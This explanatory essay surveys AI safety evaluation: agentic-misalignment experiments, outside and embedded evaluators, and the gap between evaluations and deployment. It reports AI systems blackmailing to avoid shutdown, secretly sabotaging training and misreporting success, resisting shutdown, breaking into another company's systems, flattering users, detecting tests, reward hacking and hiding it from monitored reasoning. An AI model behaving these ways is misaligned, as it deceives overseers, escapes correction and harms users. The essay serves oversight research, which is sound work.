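In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models from several companies took harmful actions while working as agents in fictional settings. In the best-known one, a model facing shutdown learned from emails that an employee was having an affair and used this to blackmail him.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticise this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers emphasised striking moments, such as when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting many of the signs without realising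 it.

Summerfield and colleagues think that some research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has similar faults. It relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. The blackmail scenario, for example, ruled out other ways for the model to achieve its goal and put it under strong pressure. The experiment showed that a model could blackmail someone, but provided little evidence of how likely models are to do so in less contrived situations.

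In some experiments where models sometimes resisted being shut down, researchers had told the model to complete a task and also to let itself be shut down before it had finished. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that a different dessert was better, and nobody would find that alarming. A control condition with harmless conflicting instructions would help researchers distinguish resistance to shutdown from ordinary confusion.

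Researchers who run these experiments can accept much of this and still defend them as early warnings. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) follow up the 2025 work with new scenarios. They say that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and that readers should treat the frequencies with caution. They aim to give developers concrete failures to measure and prevent before agents have more authority.

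In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to remove some of a model's internal representations during training, and the project's message history showed that Gemini had objected and been overruled. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced a file with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing. It reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly about changes missing from its report.

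Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models never did, although they often intervened openly without permission. These differences partly answer the criticism, because a scenario that forced models to sabotage the project would have had much the same effect on all of them. But the team had refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different version might have led another model to secretly sabotage the project.

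With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model that never did it in 20 runs could still do it up to 14% of the time.

Even a precise rate would apply only to this scenario. To estimate how often sabotage will happen in practice, a developer would also need to know how often agents meet similar situations. If one agent task in a million resembles the scenario, and a model sabotages half of those, it will sabotage one task in two million. If one task in 1,000 resembles it, the model will sabotage one in 2,000. Importance sampling also needs the frequency of such situations to calculate its weights, but nobody knows that frequency for an invented scenario.

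Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model in such a scenario may just be playing a role, as an actor can play a gangster without being one. This is a good reason not to infer that the model has lasting goals, but an agent with access to real files can damage them whether or not it is playing a role. If a dramatic story prompts the behaviour, though, it should be rarer in everyday work. Researchers could test this by removing the dramatic details one at a time.

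These experiments are most useful when a developer can act on a single example. If a developer has argued that its model would never sabotage research, one clear case of sabotage refutes the argument. The developer can then change the model's training and run the scenario again. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has made substantial progress on its original blackmail tests in this way. But better results on those tests don't guarantee that the model will behave well in situations the developer hasn't thought of.

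### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Developers may be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have happened before. For an agent's sabotage to cause serious harm, the agent has to encounter a situation that prompts sabotage, decide to sabotage the work, and get past an automated monitor and then a human reviewer. Developers can study each step separately and multiply the probabilities, as with the stages of a biological attack. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. People often use the step's overall probability instead, which is correct only if the steps are independent.

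Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a situation that could prompt sabotage, and the agent sabotages a tenth of those. The monitor and the reviewer each miss 1% of sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, sabotage gets past both in one task in 100 million. But the sabotage that the monitor misses is likely to be the subtlest, so the reviewer may miss half of it. The rate would then be one in 2 million, 50 times higher. A company whose agents do a million tasks a day would have one undetected case every two days on average, rather than one every 100 days.

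Steps can depend on each other even when there is no direct connection between them. Suppose a developer has four safeguards against misuse, and each one stops 90% of attempts. If they were independent, only one attempt in 10,000 would get past all four. But some people are much better than others at getting around safeguards:

| | Share of attempts | Chance of passing one safeguard | Chance of passing all four |
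|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10% | 82% | 45% |
| Amateurs | 90% | 2% | 0.00002% |
| All attempts | 100% | 10% | 4.5% |

The true figure is 4.5%, or about 450 times the estimate. Each safeguard still stops 90% of attempts overall, and for any one person the four safeguards work independently. The estimate is too low because people who pass the first safeguard are more likely to be experts, who will probably pass the others too. The steps towards a biological attack may have the same problem, since someone with the skill to complete one difficult step is more likely than most people to complete the next.

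Dependence can also make a catastrophe less likely than multiplying the probabilities suggests. If 10% of people could carry out some attack and 1% would want to, multiplying gives one person in 1,000 who both could and would. The true figure is lower if people with the necessary training are less likely than others to want to hurt anyone.

Dividing a failure into more steps can make it look less likely than it is. Someone who lists ten steps and gives each an 80% chance will conclude that the whole chain has an 11% chance. But each success may make the next more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given those before it, the chain has a 50% chance. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, whose probabilities have to be added.

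Errors in the individual estimates also compound. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five are too low by a factor of three, perhaps because the same optimistic person made them, the product will be too low by a factor of 243.

The best remedy is to measure each step only on the cases that passed the earlier steps. Eshra and colleagues' method does this automatically, since each round begins with the worst prompts from the round before. A developer can test its safeguards in a similar way. It could plant 10,000 examples of sabotage, collect the 100 or so that the monitor misses, and give only those to the reviewers, mixed in with ordinary work. If the reviewers miss half of them, the developer has measured the 50% it needs for its calculation, at least for the kinds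 of sabotage it thought to plant.

Steps that depend on events outside the developer's control, such as how many people will attempt an attack, are harder to estimate. The developer may have only expert judgement for these, and one very uncertain step makes the overall estimate very uncertain. The developer can still use the calculation to decide what to study or fix first. In the sabotage example, a second reviewer who caught 90% of what the first one missed would cut the risk by a factor of ten, and the developer could work this out without knowing how often agents will meet a situation that prompts sabotage.

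## How much can outside evaluators see before a model is released?

Many methods for predicting rare failures require more access than just asking a model questions. Some require the model's weights or word-by-word probabilities, and others require permission to plant sabotage in a company's own work. A developer can arrange this for itself, but outside evaluators have only the access the developer allows.

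Outside evaluators are still useful because a developer has reason to want its own model to pass. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time.

### Queries, internals and information

With black-box access, evaluators can send a model queries and read its answers but can't look inside it. Such access can still be useful, especially if the developer lets them read the model's written reasoning, switch off its safety filters and test a version without the training that makes it refuse requests. Evaluators who have only the public product often can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or has been trained not to use it.

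Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. Evaluators who can only collect answers would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but with the probabilities they could calculate how often it occurs directly. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little further on the evaluators' own examples. If a small amount of extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably had most of it already.

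With white-box access, evaluators can read and change what happens inside the model. They can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming or has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour. Evaluators who can only send queries would have to guess the trigger. The evidence that white-box methods work comes from models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed commercial model.

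Evaluators also need information they can't easily get from the model itself, such as what data it was trained on, which tools it will have and how its safeguards work. If they know the developer's standing instructions to the model, they can check whether it failed a dangerous task because of an instruction rather than a lack of ability. The developer's own test results also help, especially when shared in detail. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful, but full transcripts would let an evaluator judge how good the internal tests were.

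Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Level 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| Level 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

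The levels are the paper's interpretation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. According to the paper, developers can clearly provide Level 2 access today.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. Backdoors are very hard to find with queries alone, even with the full training data. But access to word probabilities can partly make up for limited time, because evaluators need fewer samples to get a precise result.

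Deeper access is valuable mainly because it reduces false negatives, so finding no problem is stronger evidence that there is none. Nobody has measured how much each access level raises the detection rate for a frontier model, so the case for Level 3 rests on the range of methods it allows.

### What a week rules out

The European code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had at most a week to test the model, well short of even Level 1.

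Suppose a team needs one day to connect a new model to its tests, two days to run them and two days to read the results. With five working days, it can complete these steps once. If it discovers on the last day that a faulty tool made a third of the tasks impossible, it will have to report results that make the model look less capable than it is. With 20 working days, the team could spend three days repairing the tool and four running the tests and reading the results again. It would still have eight days to design a new test for anything strange it had noticed.

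Repeating a test also takes time. A model that completes a dangerous task one time in five has an 80% chance of failing a single attempt. Ten attempts have about an 89% chance of revealing the ability, but they take ten times as long unless the team can run them in parallel.

Evaluators who are short of time tend to rely on basic prompting and existing tests, including public benchmarks. These methods can find obvious problems fairly quickly, but they are much worse at showing that a model has no other problems, which is what a developer usually wants to say before release.

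A longer evaluation window, such as four weeks, delays the release unless the developer keeps changing the model during that time, in which case it may release a version that the evaluators never saw. Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by starting on earlier versions during training and using the last few days to check what has changed.

### Use begins before release

Even if outside evaluators get plenty of time with a model before its release, they may start too late to catch risks from its use inside the company. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, with Claude writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems. A model could secretly sabotage such work for weeks before anyone outside the company tested it. Internal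 use can also harm outsiders directly. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A planned release often prompts outside testing, so a model that the developer never plans to release may get none. A test of the finished model can also miss what happened in training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Apollo in which signs of scheming grew during training and could then disappear from view as the model learned to describe its reasoning in more innocent-sounding terms.

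The risk from internal deployment also depends on things outside the model. An agent that occasionally deletes files is much more dangerous if it can reach the company's main code than if it works in an isolated copy. Evaluators therefore need information they can't get by querying the model: what agents have permission to do, how much of their work a monitor checks, and what staff do when the monitor raises an alarm.

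For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored those models. This allowed outside testing to start earlier, while the companies were using the models internally. However, the questionnaire answers could include only what each company knew and was willing to write down.

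### Evaluators with desks and laptops

An embedded assessment is a review by independent evaluators who have employee-like access at an AI developer. They can test internal systems, read internal documents and question the people who wrote them, then compare what they learn from each.

METR carried out the first such exercise in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described some of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. They also found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Both teams were small and looked at only part of a company's defences,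 yet they found problems the company had missed. This is good evidence that outside checks are useful, but it doesn't show how many problems are left.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop tools for understanding what happens inside models.

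These arrangements differ in how freely evaluators can choose what to examine. In the March pilot, METR examined an agreed set of systems for a fixed time. Its team now has continuing access at Anthropic, so it can investigate unexpected findings or check whether a fix still works a month later. Each of OpenAI's four evaluators works within an agreed scope. Several specialists may cover more than one team could, but a developer that has to agree to the scope can keep evaluators away from the areas that worry it most. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant evaluators' requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should have to explain to the evaluators.

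When a review has a fixed length, evaluators have to say in advance how long they need, without knowing what they will find. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. A developer can also choose when to invite a one-off review, and may pick a time when it expects to do well.

Developers also keep some control over what the public learns. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions. Amodei proposed limiting redactions to information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else. Under this proposal, a developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information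 and ask them to delay publication. A delay can protect the public while the company fixes a weakness, but a report that comes out after the model is useless for deciding whether to release it.

Outside evaluators get their funding from different sources. Donations fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though developers have also given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic has an agreement with the consultancy Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that pooled or government funding would be better, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet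 for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Two documents that METR published on November 5, 2026 give an early idea of what the public gets from this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than Amodei had proposed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

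METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended heavily on redacted information. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

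In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data, and outsiders with only the public version would have had a hard time making that argument.

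METR had disagreed with Anthropic before, when it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR later issued an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report. An evaluator can therefore have some influence even without the power to stop a release.

### Secrets, staff time and delay

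Developers have good reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and fuller access could help someone reconstruct parts of it. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a company's safeguards has knowledge an attacker would want. People who evaluate several companies could also accidentally carry ideas from one to another. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, and only some staff can see the most sensitive material. But in August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and they later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

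Giving evaluators access on site can be safer than giving them remote access. Remote evaluators often need passwords or keys that work over the internet, which a thief could also use. An on-site evaluator can use a company laptop in a company room. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices at the banks they inspect and have read-only access to the banks' systems. International nuclear inspectors keep to agreed points within a site, and the country's own representatives may accompany them.

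Other industries also restrict where inspectors can work next. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that AI evaluators who had to wait before joining a rival developer could in some ways be less of a threat to trade secrets than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

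Evaluators also take up staff time. Someone has to vet them, set up their access and answer their questions, and lawyers may have to read every document before the evaluators see it. Standard contracts would help, as would a staff member assigned to work with evaluators. Permanent access also avoids some of the work of setting up again for each visit. American nuclear plants, for example, each have at least two resident inspectors, and examiners are continuously present at the country's largest banks.

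Delay is a stronger objection to a long test just before release than to an embedded assessment. Evaluators who are already inside can test intermediate versions of a model while training continues. They need to delay a release only if they find something serious, and then the delay may well be justified.

Legal risk is harder to avoid, and better security does not reduce it. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong. A developer may fear that an evaluator's notes will end up in court in the same way. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, only companies that invite scrutiny take on this risk. Public credit for openness may offset some of that disadvantage, but only a requirement on all developers would remove it.

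### Access by permission

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. One of Gyges's main complaints is that Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its examiners. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors.

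The complaint about staff is hard to dispute. Six people can't examine everything that a frontier developer does, and the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More money will help, but few people have the right skills, and many of them have worked for developers or have friends who do. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, rotate between reviews where possible, and have colleagues from outside the developer check their findings.

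METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. It relies on donations, so it has no fee to lose, but it could lose its access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. In its November review, METR disputed a warning threshold but agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to use, which would put both sides under the most pressure.

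A public promise gives evaluators some protection, because people would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement just after a critical report. They would be much less likely to notice slower answers or stricter redactions. It would help if evaluators reported every refusal and delay, even when they could not describe what they had asked for.

Some proposed contracts would let a developer block an evaluator's report, provided the public is still told that the review took place. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and find serious problems in 20, and developers block half of those 20 reports. Of the 90 published reports, 10 will describe serious problems, so the problem rate will appear to be 11% rather than 20%. Because all ten blocked reports describe serious problems, a missing report is itself a warning, but the public won't know it is missing if the developer can also keep the review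 secret.

Being paid by the company under review creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow detailed legal rules on independence and have accounting standards to apply. Accenture will be paid by the company it evaluates, in a field that does not yet have such standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has proposed that embedded evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and this contract does not appear to meet that condition.

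### What full access leaves unseen

Outside evaluators who work inside a company may still miss what its staff don't want them to know. People may choose their words more carefully when an evaluator is in the room, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator can't read. Evaluators also can't observe, before release, how millions of customers will use a model. Outside evaluators working at Anthropic or OpenAI learn little about developers that have not given outside evaluators access.

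Anthropic has complete access to its own models and still misses problems. It reviews its training environments for any that might encourage a model to seek power, but it says that some problematic ones got through and that it hasn't measured how well the reviews work. Its automated tests also found no severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, even though the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders with the same access and tests would probably have missed this too, so they add most when they bring different tests and expertise. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about the METR arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

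Nobody has a good test for some of the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people have started to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is much to verify. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to pass them. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that researchers can argue about it and gradually work out better standards. If a developer redacts the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion, other researchers can't check the conclusion or use that evidence to look for better ways to measure the risk.

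## Do tests before release predict how a model behaves in use?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By April 27 the new version was clearly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

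### What OpenAI's tests showed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's offline evaluations, in which a model answers prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The small number of people who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style than about flattery, and no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it.

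OpenAI had to weigh good A/B test results against a few testers' unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said that this was the wrong call. The decision was more defensible than it looks in hindsight, since the testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences between answers, and how they used the model. OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings to train the update. Since people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, this training had pushed the model towards pleasing people, which is also what the A/B test measured.

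The ratings were one of several changes in the update, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A developer that tests each change separately can easily miss this kind of problem.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. For some models, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model early and give feedback. The new tests should catch another sycophantic update. The promise to give more weight to hands-on testing matters more for problems that nobody has written a test for, but outsiders will find it much harder to check whether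 OpenAI keeps that promise.

### Four sources of the gap

Researchers use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes an emerging consensus that the gap needs closing promptly, even among countries that disagree about how to regulate AI.

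Tests often measure something narrower than their names suggest. A medical benchmark may measure how well a model answers exam questions, but not how well it handles a real patient who leaves out an important symptom or misunderstands the answer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that had done well on benchmarks gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses.

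*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had ordinary answers rewritten in a more caring and informal style, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged, and then trained models on them. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a developer that looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the change was cosmetic.

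Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only after deployment. But the researchers found these errors without releasing the models to the public, so a developer could have found them too if it had looked for them.

Real use is also more varied than any set of tests. Researchers have got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something rather than how to do it. Developers can be wrong about what people use a model for. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

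People use a product that combines a model with standing instructions, memory of past conversations and tools such as a web browser. A developer can change any of these without changing the model. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by rewriting its instructions, and found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often successive ChatGPT models misbehaved in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. New instructions and changes in what people asked may each explain some of this variation. A test just before release therefore measures a product that may soon behave differently.

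The last source of the gap is that models can often distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. This is harder to deal with because improving a model can make it worse.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, is to show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone wanted a useful answer or wanted to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

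The team then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested from each company did better than its predecessors. On an earlier benchmark that Needham and colleagues published in 2025, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The two benchmarks use different transcripts and questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

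Small differences between models may not mean much, even on the same benchmark. All the models that Li and colleagues compared were more likely to classify a conversation as real if a Claude model wrote the replies. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations and could change how the compared models ranked.

To learn whether a model thinks unprompted about being tested, researchers read the reasoning it writes before it answers. In Apollo Research's 2025 scheming tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work with OpenAI, Marius Hobbhahn described a training run in which the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the alignment training that Apollo and OpenAI tried, which was meant to make a model behave better, at least doubled the rate.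 Anthropic reported that during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the rate rose from 20% to 80% on one set of artificial scenarios, which closely resembled scenarios used to train the model.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used both approaches on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will check or grade its work. Some of their tests were for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

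| Source of GPT-5.2's work | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |

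GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

The model mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of the scheming tests. In the rest, it may not have considered that it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test without writing so. Counting these mentions therefore gives a minimum for how often models notice they are being tested.

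Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for awareness of being tested instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it to decide what to do. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the test results unreliable.

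### What a clean result is worth

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem because it can change how the model behaves. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review of research on how language models work, describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. When researchers removed that reasoning, covert actions could become more common. OpenAI has also written that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

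Suppose one model in ten would sabotage its users' work, and a test catches 90% of these models and never flags a harmless one. A clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If half of the dangerous models that would have been caught instead recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.8%. A bad result is still as informative as before, because only dangerous models fail.

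In real tests, a model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real. If 5% of the harmless models in the example did this, only half of the models that failed would be dangerous.

When a test shows bad behaviour, testers can read the model's reasoning, make the scenario more realistic and run it again to see whether the behaviour persists. A result with no bad behaviour is much harder to investigate. Unless the model's reasoning mentions the test, a safe model and one that behaves well only because it detected the test may produce very similar transcripts.

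It would help if models always suspected they were being tested, because they would then have no special reason to behave better during a test. Ivanov, a researcher who designs alignment tests, argues that the important question is whether models can tell tests from real use. If they can't, some suspicion during real use is an acceptable side effect.

### When training spoils the measure

A developer may be tempted to train a model to stop mentioning tests or shortcuts in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally did something similar in one training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by not writing about shortcuts.

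In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

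In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

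A measure often becomes less reliable once people try to improve it directly, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Examples include OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in training and Anthropic's training of Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled its tests. Developers have to fix the problems their tests find, since that is the purpose of testing, but they can keep some tests entirely separate from training. Even these gradually become less informative if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes them.

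Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring models even if developers never penalise it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Either ability could make it easier for a model to hide what it is doing from a monitor. The paper found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase its control over what it writes. It calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

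Developers may also find out about such an ability late. Cheng wrote in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI described an early version of this method, called production evaluations, in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed it into deployment simulation. They take conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is a forecast of how common it will be after release, and OpenAI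 can later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series models, released between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying information first. They compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

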